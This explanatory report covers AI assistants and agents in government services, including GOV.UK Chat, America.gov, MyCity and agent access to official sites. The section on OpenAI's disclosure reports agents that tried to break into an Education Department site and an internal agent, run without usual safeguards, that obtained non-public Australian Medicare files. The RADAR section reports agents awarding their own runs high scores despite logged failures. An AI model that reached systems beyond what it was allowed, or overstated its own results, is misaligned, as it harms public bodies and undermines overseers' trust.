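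Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR report, notes that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one time in four, and ChatGPT's one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have registered too late.

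Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. According to McQue, the non-profit said it got comparable results on the ordinary web version. If so, inactive safeguards can't explain much of the error rate. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. October's figure is lower, but it excludes answers that were only incomplete, so it is not evidence of improvement.

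OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships to supply their chatbots with reliable election information, but Schaul and Duncan found serious errors in the voter guides. Many of the errors came from websites that appeared to have used AI to write their text. Election offices can correct their own pages but have no control over those sites.

### What public bodies can fix

Departments can at least remove their own outdated pages. The Department for Business and Trade searched for guidance that had no owner, no update in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time. It found 150 pages and redirected them, some to an archive. It decided against marking them as out of date with a banner because people in earlier user research had skipped such banners. This was a small start for a site the size of GOV.UK, and the criteria miss any outdated page that people still read.

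Many old pages stay up because no one knows whose job it is to remove them. Wilson (2026), in *Content isn’t static*, describes trying to find the owners of pages at the same department. Government reorganisations had moved responsibilities to other departments without changing the labels on the pages. Teams were reluctant to delete pages they hadn't written, so they usually kept them. When an assistant repeats an error from such a page, it is unclear who is responsible, even within government.

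Deleting old pages does not remove every outdated figure, because AI tools also take figures from old press releases, which governments have good reason to preserve as a record. A reader of the department's blog also asked whether the tools could still find the archived copies and repeat the old fee. Better pages may help: Di Tunno and Starr's team reports that Copilot gave a more accurate answer about energy ratings for holiday lets after the department published a new page. However, this is a single example, and Microsoft may have changed Copilot in the meantime.

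The Department for Education's designers want each paragraph to make sense on its own, so that an assistant can safely quote it without the rest of the page. For example, a sentence giving the rate of Guardian's Allowance would also include the condition that the claimant must qualify for Child Benefit. Repeating conditions makes a page longer for people who read all of it. The CIVI results suggest that helping assistants find the right page would prevent more errors than clearer wording. But the models in that test received the whole page, so the results are weak evidence about paragraphs quoted on their own.

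Jordan and colleagues recommend one authoritative page for each service, with a date and labels that software can read. They also suggest adding an llms.txt file, which directs AI models to a site's most reliable content. These steps are cheap and often help human readers too, but they work only if the companies that build search engines and assistants use them. Japan's Digital Agency has gone furthest in publishing official information in formats designed for AI, yet Japan ranked 51st in RADAR. The programme is recent, so models may not yet have been trained on the new material.

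A more ambitious remedy is to take the legal reasoning away from the language model. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the model handles only the conversation with the citizen. The model turns what the citizen writes into facts, a separate program applies the rules to those facts, and the model then puts the result into ordinary language. Experts encode the rules as a diagram in which each box is a step and each arrow shows what must happen first or what must follow.

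This approach is being tried on a 21-page Danish guideline about grants for students with disabilities. According to page 14, the agency must set a deadline when it asks a student for more medical information. A student who neither replies nor asks for more time will get a decision based on what the agency already has, which often means a rejection. In the encoded version, the agency's request creates a duty to set a deadline, and the deadline creates a duty for the student to respond. The program tracks which steps are possible and which are overdue. It can also show which rule led to an answer, so a court or ombudsman would have some reasoning to examine.

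The same group has built a prototype chatbot for Denmark's Covid-19 rules on close contacts. Those rules changed often, and someone would have had to update the program each time. Encoding law by hand is slow, which has held back such systems for decades, and a program cannot settle questions that the law leaves to an official's judgment. The language model can also get the citizen's situation wrong, such as whether they live with the infected person, and the program would then apply the rules to the wrong facts. People who use ChatGPT would benefit only if the state let outside assistants use the program and OpenAI chose to connect to it.

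## Government assistants built on private models

A government that runs its own assistant can decide which pages the assistant draws on and what it does when those pages don't cover a question. Britain officially launched GOV.UK Chat in May 2026, and the United States followed with America.gov in September. Both governments rent their language models from private companies. The governments control much of what citizens see, but the companies decide when to release new models and retire old ones.

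### Who controls which layer

Several organisations share control of GOV.UK Chat.

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Official content | Supplies the rules, rates and deadlines | Departments write most of the pages; the Government Digital Service decides which ones the assistant may use |
| Retrieval | Finds passages that match the question | The Government Digital Service, using an Amazon model to compare meanings |
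| Instructions and filters | Set the rules for answering and block unsuitable questions and answers | The Government Digital Service |
| Language model | Sorts the question and writes the answer | Anthropic develops it; the Government Digital Service chooses which model to use |
| Cloud host | Runs the system and gives it access to the model | Amazon |

A search that compares only meanings can pick an obsolete page because it closely matches the question, which may be why the old £13 charity fee appeared in Google's summary. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a second step that re-orders the results. The team reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and gave each type a weight, so that current and relevant guidance moves up the list. This step might not have kept out the old fee, because an outdated guide can be the same type of document as a current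 one.

The team also instructs the model to cite the pages it relies on and to give a partial answer when the guidance covers only part of the question.

But the rented model also has some control, because it selects how to respond to each question from options the team has defined. If Claude mistakes a factual question for a request for advice, the user may not get the rules at all. A new version of Claude could therefore change which questions get an answer, even if the government changed nothing.

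### From prototype to launch

The team built its first prototype in July 2023. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that the system originally used the same technology as ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude models. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people had access to the assistant in the GOV.UK app and asked 2,670 questions in four weeks.

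During the pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the system into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer. The team reports that its filters stopped all of them, though it could count only the attempts it noticed.

In the first pilot, the assistant also left some ambiguous questions unanswered, so the team let it ask for clarification. If someone types "help with my grandson", it might now ask what kind of help they mean. The assistant answers 88% of questions within its scope, which is the guidance published on GOV.UK.

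An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average. The newest models were more powerful but slower than earlier ones, and the team put accuracy before speed. Users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers. Showing the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest would shorten the wait, but the team would first have to redesign some of its filters.

The official launch came on 14 May 2026, seven weeks after the quiet release. By then the app had 563,000 registered users, and about 7,800 people, or 1.4% of that number, had tried the assistant. That share is a poor measure of demand, because the government had not yet publicised it. The assistant is available only on smartphones. When a reader asked what people without one should do, the Government Digital Service pointed to the ordinary website and said it planned to explore a web version.

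GOV.UK Chat can explain the conditions for Guardian's Allowance, for example, but it isn't meant to give advice, such as telling a particular grandmother whether she should claim. Some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records. The service can't arrange that yet, but the team hopes eventually to pass users on to staff in the right department.

### What 90% accuracy means

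Subject experts and automated tools, including language models, score the assistant's answers. They check whether each fact matches GOV.UK, whether the answer leaves out necessary details, and whether it keeps to the pages the search found. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published content. By this measure, accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest.

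According to the Government Digital Service, the other 10% of answers were often incomplete, addressing some parts of a question and missing others. For example, an answer might fail if it gave the right rate of Guardian's Allowance but omitted the Child Benefit condition, and that omission could mislead a claimant. However, the scoring treats GOV.UK as correct, so an answer that faithfully repeats an out-of-date page can pass.

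The team also reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but doesn't name those assistants or give their scores. A test that rewards agreement with GOV.UK favours a product that draws only on GOV.UK, although such agreement is a reasonable standard for most questions about British benefits and taxes.

If the 90% applies to the answered questions within the assistant's scope, the two rates can be combined. For 1,000 such questions:

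1,000 × 0.88 = 880 answers

880 × 0.90 = 792 accurate answers

Another 88 answers would be wrong or incomplete, and 120 questions would get no answer. Getting no answer is probably less harmful than getting a bad one, because those users know they still need to look elsewhere.

The calculation is rough because the team does not say whether both rates come from the same set of questions. It also leaves out questions beyond the assistant's scope. In the second pilot, the team reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions, about half of all those asked. If the other half were out of scope rather than just unreviewed, the assistant would answer only about 400 of every 1,000 questions accurately.

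Some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, Trendall reports, and the technology department believes the assistant could handle up to half of the queries. If 50,000 in-scope questions a day moved to GOV.UK Chat at these rates, about 4,400 people a day would get a wrong or incomplete answer. Call-centre staff make mistakes too, and without knowing how often, we can't tell whether callers would be better or worse informed.

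User ratings can't settle this. In a survey of 45 app users, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied, which corresponds to 33 and 29 people. Sampling error alone means the true share who found it useful could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. Nearly 70% of users also found the 2023 prototype useful, even though the team still saw accuracy as a clear weakness at the time.

### America.gov

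President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 and signed an executive order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with it, according to Robles (2026) in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*. Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, led the work for the administration. Google is the technology partner, but the site uses Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, as well as Google's Gemini.

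Oberoi (2026) reports in *The US government now has an AI chatbot* that the site draws on more than 29,000 official sources. People can type a question or speak it in English, Spanish or French, or upload a letter from an agency and ask what it means, all without an account. For now, the site only provides information. The government plans to let people complete forms, applications and renewals there from 2027, and a mistake could then cause an error in someone's Medicare enrolment.

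Reporters asked it about politics on launch day. It answered that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election and that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome, both of which contradicted the president. It also contradicted him on grocery prices, using government figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, the newsletter writer Legum (2026) describes getting that answer in the morning and a refusal in the afternoon. By the evening, the chatbot was answering such questions again.

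The next morning, the chatbot refused to tell Lotz, a reporter at Axios, who had won the 2020 election, saying that it did "not provide political commentary, including election results" (*Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, 2026). It gave the result to another Axios journalist, in Arkansas, and by the time the article appeared that afternoon, it was giving Lotz the result too. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP published in The Straits Times, describes a similar refusal on election fraud. But on the same day the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden had been the worst ever.

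Nobody outside the project has established whether anyone changed the chatbot or, if so, who did. The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated" to give accurate information. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, did not immediately answer Axios's questions about the chatbot's filters.

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A question close to the line between factual and political may fall on either side of it by chance, and Gemini and Grok may treat the same question differently. The site also stores some answers for up to two hours and reuses them. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible, but said the filters might also be steering answers towards what the president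 or his party wants.

The chatbot both answered and refused questions on the same morning. This could be due to chance, a difference between the two models, or a change to the instructions that reached some users later because stored answers delayed its effect. Legum writes that the administration censored the chatbot, but the screenshots show only that its answers changed. A dated public log of changes to the models, instructions and filters would let anyone, including Congress, check whether any of these changed before the answers did.

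The refusals also seem inconsistent with the chatbot's stated scope, since it told Lotz that it covered "official information", which includes the result of a presidential election. A public service can reasonably avoid political commentary, and GOV.UK Chat also declines questions outside published guidance. But whoever sets these limits can keep an inconvenient fact out of the service without publishing anything false.

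### When the official source is wrong

Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News's medical correspondent, asked America.gov's AI chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. Gounder (2026) reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that the chatbot got some right and some wrong. Its health answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

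One of these is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. For decades, the scientific consensus has been that vaccines do not cause autism. In November 2025 the agency changed its website to claim, falsely, that a link could not be ruled out, as the health research organisation KFF explains in *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025). According to the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page, the health department has begun assessing the causes of autism and will add its findings there.

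An assistant that summarised this page faithfully would mislead parents, yet it could pass a test that checks whether its answers agree with official sources. Better retrieval would not help, because the assistant would already have found the right page. A private assistant that also draws on medical journals might give a better answer, so its independence from the government is an advantage on this kind of question.

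America.gov's chatbot could contradict the president about prices because a statistics agency had published figures that conflicted with his claims. Restricting an assistant to official sources therefore works well as long as the agencies that produce them can publish accurate information that the government of the day dislikes.

### MyCity

New York City's MyCity chatbot stayed online long after outsiders had exposed its errors. The city launched it in October 2023 to help business owners understand local rules, and built it on Microsoft's AI platform. In March 2024 The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, found that users who followed some of the chatbot's advice would be breaking the law. It told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers.

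The city kept the chatbot running. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it unusable and said he would close it to save money. The city owned the service, and its agencies enforced some of the rules the chatbot got wrong, but this had not prevented the errors. Public ownership did give New Yorkers an official they could question and replace, but it took almost two years and an election fought mostly over other issues before a mayor moved to close the chatbot.

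### Owning the interface and renting the model

GOV.UK Chat has already changed models, which is the strongest evidence that a government can avoid being tied to one supplier. The team owns the instructions, the filters and the tests, so it can run the same questions through a new model and compare the results. A department that bought a finished chatbot from one company would find this harder. Changing the host would probably be more work than changing the model, because GOV.UK Chat uses Amazon's platform to access Claude and an Amazon model for search.

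Agencies can also come to depend on a supplier's prices. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that American agencies could have Google's AI tools for $0.47 per agency through 2026. Agencies that reorganise their work around the tools at this promotional price may face a very different bill later. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA's agreement with OpenAI was one of three AI deals about to expire in September 2026, and that its replacement runs through 2028 and charges by use. These agreements cover agencies' use of AI in general, so the cost of America.gov can't be worked out from them. But under a contract that charges by use, a public assistant costs more as people ask it more questions.

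Suppliers also want to sell agencies more than the model. Three weeks after America.gov opened, Google launched a version of Gemini for government services, which it called an "agentic solution" (Will, 2026, *Google launches Gemini for government services as new 'agentic solution'*). An agency that bought its instructions and filters along with the model would have less to take with it if it left the supplier.

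Contracts can give a government some control over the parts of an assistant that it doesn't own. GSA has drafted a standard clause for buying AI, and Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the companies that objected to a revised version. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that their complaints included a set of "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. A rule against bias could protect citizens from a slanted model. It could also let the administration press suppliers about answers it dislikes, so it matters who judges whether a model is biased.

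### Publicly run models

A government could go further and run the model itself. It would then decide when to upgrade, keep citizens' questions on its own computers, and let auditors test the exact version that produced a disputed answer. It wouldn't have to train a model from scratch, because many developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

A reader of the Government Digital Service's blog asked why it hadn't used an open-source model. Sam Dub, the lead product manager, replied that the team had tested open-source models along with others and chosen the one that gave the most accurate answers at an acceptable speed. The agency has not published the scores, so outsiders can't tell how much accuracy it would have lost by choosing an open-source model.

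Results from other tests are mixed. Majithia and colleagues tested models without search and found that the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B scored almost as well as Claude 4.5 Haiku. Liu and colleagues had models do their own searching, and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 did far worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main obstacle in that second test was finding the right page, so a government with a good search system of its own might lose less accuracy by choosing an open model than the gap suggests.

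Running a model also costs money when nobody is using it. In its first seven weeks, GOV.UK Chat received about 300 questions a day. At 10.7 seconds each, a system that handled them one at a time would have been busy for less than an hour a day. Renting by use makes sense at that level, because the government's own specialised computers would be idle for most of the day. If 50,000 questions a day moved from call centres, the same system would need about 150 hours of processing a day, and owning the equipment would be easier to justify. The government would still have to replace the model as better ones appeared and pay engineers to secure it.

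Switzerland has shown that public institutions can train a model too. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with its training methods and data sources. Outsiders can therefore inspect it far more closely than Claude or Gemini. But openness doesn't make a model good at explaining benefit rules, so a government would still have to test Apertus for that job.

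Ukraine's digital ministry opened Diia.AI for public testing in September 2025, using Google's Gemini. The assistant can answer questions and issue an income certificate. Depending on a foreign company's servers for a public service is a serious risk for a country at war, and the ministry is also backing a national language model that can run on computers in Ukraine. The developers chose Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, as its starting point. Google will still have shaped much of what the model learned, but it can't switch off a copy that Ukraine runs itself.

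## Agents that act for a citizen on government websites

An agent can both explain a public service and carry out its steps for a citizen. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). There is little evidence yet that many people use agents on government websites. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases in which officials or other credible sources linked a surge in requests to AI. In almost all of them, people used a model to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. But an office often can't tell whether a person or an agent is operating a browser, so some use of agents may go unnoticed.

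### From search to receipt

Suppose the grandmother who wants to claim Guardian's Allowance needs a copy of her grandson's birth certificate. She asks an agent to order one online and then fill in a benefit claim.

The agent first has to find the official site, and it may go to the wrong one. When Jordan and colleagues sent agents to look for birth certificates in Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which don't offer them online, the agents ended up on private sites. When an agent does reach the official site, the office sees a network address and a description of the browser, which may or may not reveal that software is in control. The office doesn't learn whom the agent is acting for.

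Next, the site either admits or blocks the visitor. Bot controls check for signs of automation, such as very rapid requests, and may set a puzzle that people solve more easily than software. These checks can suggest that a visitor is software, but not that a citizen sent it. If the site blocks a citizen's agent, the log entry may look much like one for a fraudster's program.

A correct password and one-time code show that someone has access to the grandmother's account and messages, and the office treats that person as her. One-time codes limit what a clerk in a Nairobi cybercafé can do, but an agent that can read her email could fetch an emailed code. If she logs in and then hands over the browser, the office's records still show only her account.

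Once an agent starts entering a claimant's data, the office can compare her name and address with its own records, but it can't tell whether she supplied the other answers or the agent guessed them. Ad Hoc's *Designing for delegation* (2025) points out that much of government's online design assumes that a person controls each step. A note beside a question can prevent a mistake if the claimant reads it, but an agent may not pass it on.

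Claim forms usually end with a declaration that the information is true. A ticked box shows that someone using the claimant's account ticked it, but not whether the claimant read the answers. An agent could fill in the rest of the form and leave the declaration to the claimant.

When the agent submits the claim, the website returns a submission time and a reference number. If the page freezes, the agent may not know whether the claim went through and may send it twice. The office holds the final answers, while the company that runs the agent may hold a log of what the citizen told the agent and which pages it read. The citizen may have only a message that the job is done. A tribunal tracing a wrong answer might need both records, but the company may have deleted its log.

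### How well agents can reach a service

The World Bank's RADAR study measures agent operability, or how reliably an agent can find and reach a public service online. For each of 166 countries, agents searched in the main official language for a way to request a copy of an existing birth certificate, or for a passport application if the first service wasn't online. They stopped where the site required a login or other personal credentials, so the study covers only the first part of using a service.

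The agents worked in two ways. In one, the model received the page's underlying code as text and chose links and fields from it. In the other, it received screenshots and decided where to click and type. Reading the code is harder on pages that build their content with scripts after loading, while working from the screen is harder when a layout is confusing or a button looks active but does nothing. Neither method was better overall. Scores were higher with the code for 83 countries, higher with the screen for 82, and about the same with both for one.

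After each attempt, the agent scored the site on five of the six parts below. The researchers calculated the sixth, navigation efficiency, from the number of steps.

| Part | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Findability | 0 or 4 | A search in the local language finds an official page |
| Portal quality | 0–4 | The site has clear menus and well-labelled controls |
| Agent permeability | 0–4 | The site lets agents in, or offers them a route of their own |
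| Service access | 0–4 | The agent finds a way to start the request, as far as the login |
| Structured access | 0–4 | Software can use the service directly, without going through the web pages |
| Navigation efficiency | 0–4 | The agent needs few steps |

The maximum is 24 points, which converts to a score out of ten. In pilot runs, agents awarded scores of 9 or 10 even when their own logs showed serious failures. The researchers then required specific evidence for high marks and had a second model review about 15% of the runs.

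In all 166 countries, assistants described public services better than agents could reach them. On average, descriptions scored about 7.8 and agents' ability to reach the services scored about 5.5, a gap of 2.37 points. The gap was widest in Saudi Arabia and South Africa, at 5.12 points each. South Africa scored 8.44 for descriptions and 3.33 for reach.

Richer countries did not have systematically larger or smaller gaps. A United Nations index of digital government explained 69% of the variation in description scores but only about a quarter of the variation in agents' scores. A government can therefore do well in conventional rankings and still have a site that is hard for agents to use.

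The claim about all 166 countries depends partly on the scoring. Structured access was zero in 84% of observations, and a site that scores zero on it can't get more than 8.3 out of ten for reach, however easily an agent moves through its pages. Côte d'Ivoire had the smallest gap, with about 7.64 for descriptions and 7.15 for reach. If it scored zero for structured access, it earned about 17.2 of the 20 points available for the other five parts. That is 8.6 out of ten, which is higher than its description score. South Africa's gap would still be more than four points without structured access.

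Jordan and colleagues warn against treating the gap between the two scores as precise, because assistants answered questions about twenty services while agents looked for one. The agents also connected from a single location in the United States, so a site that blocks foreign visitors would get a low score even if a resident's agent could reach it. The researchers suspect that newer portals do badly because they rely heavily on scripts and aggressive bot controls, but they didn't measure how the portals were built.

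### Which barriers are legitimate

A low score doesn't always mean a government should make access easier. Jordan and colleagues apply their advice to public information, such as eligibility rules, fees and office locations. They argue that barriers around logins, payments and identity checks often work as intended. Criminals also use software, for example to try stolen passwords on many accounts.

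For the information pages, they recommend stable web addresses and text that appears without scripts. They would limit the number of requests per visitor instead of blocking all automation, and add checks when behaviour looks suspicious. They acknowledge that some of these changes also help hostile software.

Governments can also give agents a separate route to public information. The US Government Publishing Office and India's statistics service have each set one up using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Neither route lets an agent apply for anything, so the harder question of whether the agent has permission to act for someone doesn't arise.

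### OpenAI's disclosure

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the agents had read public information from the Census Bureau and from two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research on public pages, and that it had found no use of SEC credentials, no access to non-public SEC information and no changes to SEC data.

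Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to break into an Education Department website. The department said it had found no evidence that its website or databases were affected. Transluce found other activity aimed at federal and state agencies, but could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

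An earlier case in Australia was more serious. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending without the usual safeguards, obtained non-public files from a portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. It emailed an address for security tips from the public, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

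*Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, expressed "extreme concern". The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

OpenAI's review concerned agents in training and evaluation, not agents working for citizens. But the Australian case shows how little a public body may know about its visitors, since Services Australia learned of this visit from OpenAI 83 days later. The public may know even less. Kumar (2026), in *OpenAI Bots Accessed Multiple Government Sites?*, reports that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations and left each to decide whether to disclose what had happened.

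In a letter of 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) gave OpenAI until 24 September to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised. A single senator can't compel a company to answer. The letter also called for mandatory independent audits.

### Delegation without a shared password

Public bodies already have ways to deal with people who act for others. In Britain, a taxpayer can authorise an accountant to handle particular taxes and can withdraw that permission. The accountant logs in with the firm's own credentials, so the tax authority can see which firm acted and for which client. In England and Wales, a person can name others to make decisions for them in a lasting power of attorney, which a public office must register before anyone can use it. An attorney must be an adult or, for property and money, a trust corporation, so an AI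 agent can't hold the role.

Anyone who uses a shared password, by contrast, appears to be the account holder and can do almost anything she can. To shut one helper out, she has to change the password for everyone.

OAuth, a widely used standard, can give an agent narrower access. The user logs in on the service's own page and approves particular permissions. The service then issues the agent a token, a string of characters that represents those permissions, so the agent never needs the password. A token could let the grandmother's agent check the progress of her claim but not change her bank details, and she could cancel the token later. It would show that she had authorised the access, but not that the agent had understood what she wanted.

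Jordan and colleagues suggest registers of certified agents that residents could use to authorise an agent to act for them. They want clear and automated reviews, because officials with broad discretion could use a register to keep agents out. They also suggest subsidies to make access equal.

SpruceID, which builds digital identity systems for American states, warns against requiring agents to send their user's identity with every request. Such a rule could create a record of everything people ask their agents to look up, including public pages about debt or disability benefits. SpruceID has a commercial interest in the question, but is right that nobody should have to identify themselves to read a public page.

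In June 2026 Estonia's government agreed to create digital identities for agents, called "AI ID codes". According to the Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), a user should be able to restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, or acting within a financial limit.

The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a related project on how an office can check whom an agent represents and what it may do. The €1 million project runs from May 2026 to April 2028. It builds on Pääsuke, an existing system for checking who may represent whom, and separates permission to read information from permission to act. Permission to act doesn't determine who must approve or sign. Under such a system, the grandmother's agent might collect her records and prepare the claim, leaving her to sign the declaration herself.

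The project plans to test one complete service, so it will be some time before anyone knows how well the approach works across government. In January 2026, Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents, which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes as the only formal framework devoted to them. The framework covers agents in general, not just those that deal with public bodies.

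### The Agentic State

Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) want much larger changes. In *The Agentic State*, they imagine agents working across ten areas of government, from public services to procurement. Luukas Ilves, the lead author, was Estonia's chief information officer. A version released in October 2025 covers twelve areas, according to HaystackID's article about the paper, also titled *The Agentic State*.

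On public services, they point out that some governments group services around events such as having a child or retiring, which can help with routine cases but miss people with several problems at once. Their example is a single mother without citizenship who gives birth in another jurisdiction while facing insecure housing and urgent medical needs. Redesigning services for a single life event has cost Estonia millions of euros, so no government can prepare a package for every combination. An agent could put together the services each person needs.

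They also want governments to open digital identity, data and software interfaces to agents run by companies, civil society groups and individuals. A citizen could then choose an agent without waiting for the state to build one. But the paper's first version mostly leaves AI regulation, AI safety and the effects on national sovereignty to later work. Citizens would need answers on those subjects before they could rely on a private agent to claim a benefit.

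The promise of customised services at "zero marginal cost" is also too strong, because even if an agent makes applying almost free for the citizen, an official may still have to check the evidence and decide a difficult case. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) warns that, without safeguards, agents could shift discretion away from human decision-makers and weaken accountability. That risk is greatest where an agent helps decide a claim, but a citizen's own agent also chooses which facts to include.

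RADAR supports part of the case by showing that many official sites are hard for agents to use. It isn't independent evidence, because Tiago Peixoto worked on both papers, and Ilves and Manuel Kilian contributed to RADAR. RADAR's agents stopped before the login, so it can't show that they could complete a claim safely.

### Who answers for a false declaration

Existing rules generally put the first responsibility on the person making the declaration. In the United States, a taxpayer signs a return under penalty of perjury even if a paid preparer completed it. The preparer must sign too, which gives the tax authority a second person to question.

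In Britain, the Finance Act 2007 allows penalties for careless errors in tax returns, including some returns filed by someone else on the taxpayer's behalf. Taxpayers can avoid a penalty for an adviser's mistake if they took reasonable care themselves. Parliament wrote these rules before AI agents existed, and the law may treat software as the taxpayer's own tool rather than as an adviser. Either way, taxpayers would have a better defence if they had checked the figures before approving them.

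Criminal liability usually requires more than a mistake. If an agent invented an answer and the grandmother approved it without noticing, she would probably lack the knowledge or dishonesty that a fraud offence requires. She could still have to repay money, because the British state can recover many overpaid benefits even when the claimant gave wrong information innocently.

The company that supplied the agent does not sign anything. Some retailers already have rules for agents that shop for their customers. Under Target's terms, anything an authorised agent buys counts as a purchase the customer authorised, according to The Executive Brief's *Estonia plans digital IDs for AI agents to prove who acted*. Those terms don't govern claims to the state. A similar rule for benefits would be simple for the office to apply, but it would make the claimant answer for errors that only the company could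 fix.

Under the principles of Estonia's project, every action must be traceable to responsible people and organisations. The project has not yet settled how a claimant and a company would share responsibility if the claimant gave the agent the right facts and the agent entered the wrong ones.

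## What happens to public bodies when filing a request becomes cheap

An agent can complete in minutes a form that would take a citizen an evening, but an official still has to read it. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore of the consultancy Public Digital describes asking an agent whether the council tax band on his house was fair. It replied that the band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested next steps. Loosemore stopped there, but he thinks the agent could have collected evidence on nearby houses, written an appeal and submitted it with one click from him, for about 12p. The valuation office would have had to consider the appeal.

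### Why lower costs bring more requests

Schmitz and colleagues explain the effect with a model from economics, in which a person files a request when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of filing:

chance of success × value of success > cost of filing

The burden of filing a request includes time, worry and any fee. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 40% chance of winning £300, so filing is worth an average of £120 to each. Measured in pounds, their burdens are spread evenly from £0 to £300, because some people find forms easy and others would lose a day's pay or dread the process. The 400 people whose burden is below £120 file. If an assistant then cuts every burden by 80%, the highest is £60, and all 1,000 file. The office gets 2.5 times as many requests, though nobody's entitlement has changed.

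Suppose another 1,000 people have the same spread of costs but only a 5% chance of winning. Filing is worth £15 to each of them, so 5% file at first and 25% file after the cut.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strong requests | 400 | 1,000 |
| Weak requests | 50 | 250 |
| All requests | 450 | 1,250 |
| Requests that succeed | about 163 | about 413 |
| Success rate | 36% | 33% |

The number of weak requests grows fivefold, because the burden of filing had deterred almost everyone with a weak case. Yet the success rate barely falls, and 250 more people win, while the office has nearly three times the work.

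People rarely calculate like this. Schmitz and colleagues accept that stigma and other pressures shape individual choices, and say the model describes crowds better than individuals. The model also assumes that people know their chances. Someone whose assistant mistakes a 5% chance for a 40% one will file as readily as someone whose chance really is 40%. Assistants can also suggest filing to people who hadn't thought of it. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, an article from the British civic technology charity mySociety, gives the example of a chatbot that offers to draft a complaint.

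How much the number of requests grows depends on how many people the effort of filing had kept away. Nearly everyone entitled to an American Social Security pension already gets one, so easier forms would add few claims. By contrast, when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, years before ChatGPT, requests rose by 33%.

### The evidence for agentic flooding

Schmitz and colleagues define agentic flooding as AI agents causing a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents. To find examples, they searched 13 areas of government, including benefits, courts and public consultations, in each of 12 countries. A Gemini model with web search proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. Further rounds of prompting gathered and challenged evidence on most of these, and a researcher made the final decision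 on each. To qualify, a service needed a plausible way for AI to make filing easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement from an official or another reputable source that AI was involved.

Only 84 services, in 11 jurisdictions, passed. Officials named AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. In 87% of cases, the mechanism was a model writing legally sophisticated text at little cost. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. Some letters to German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages. Some of these courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025.

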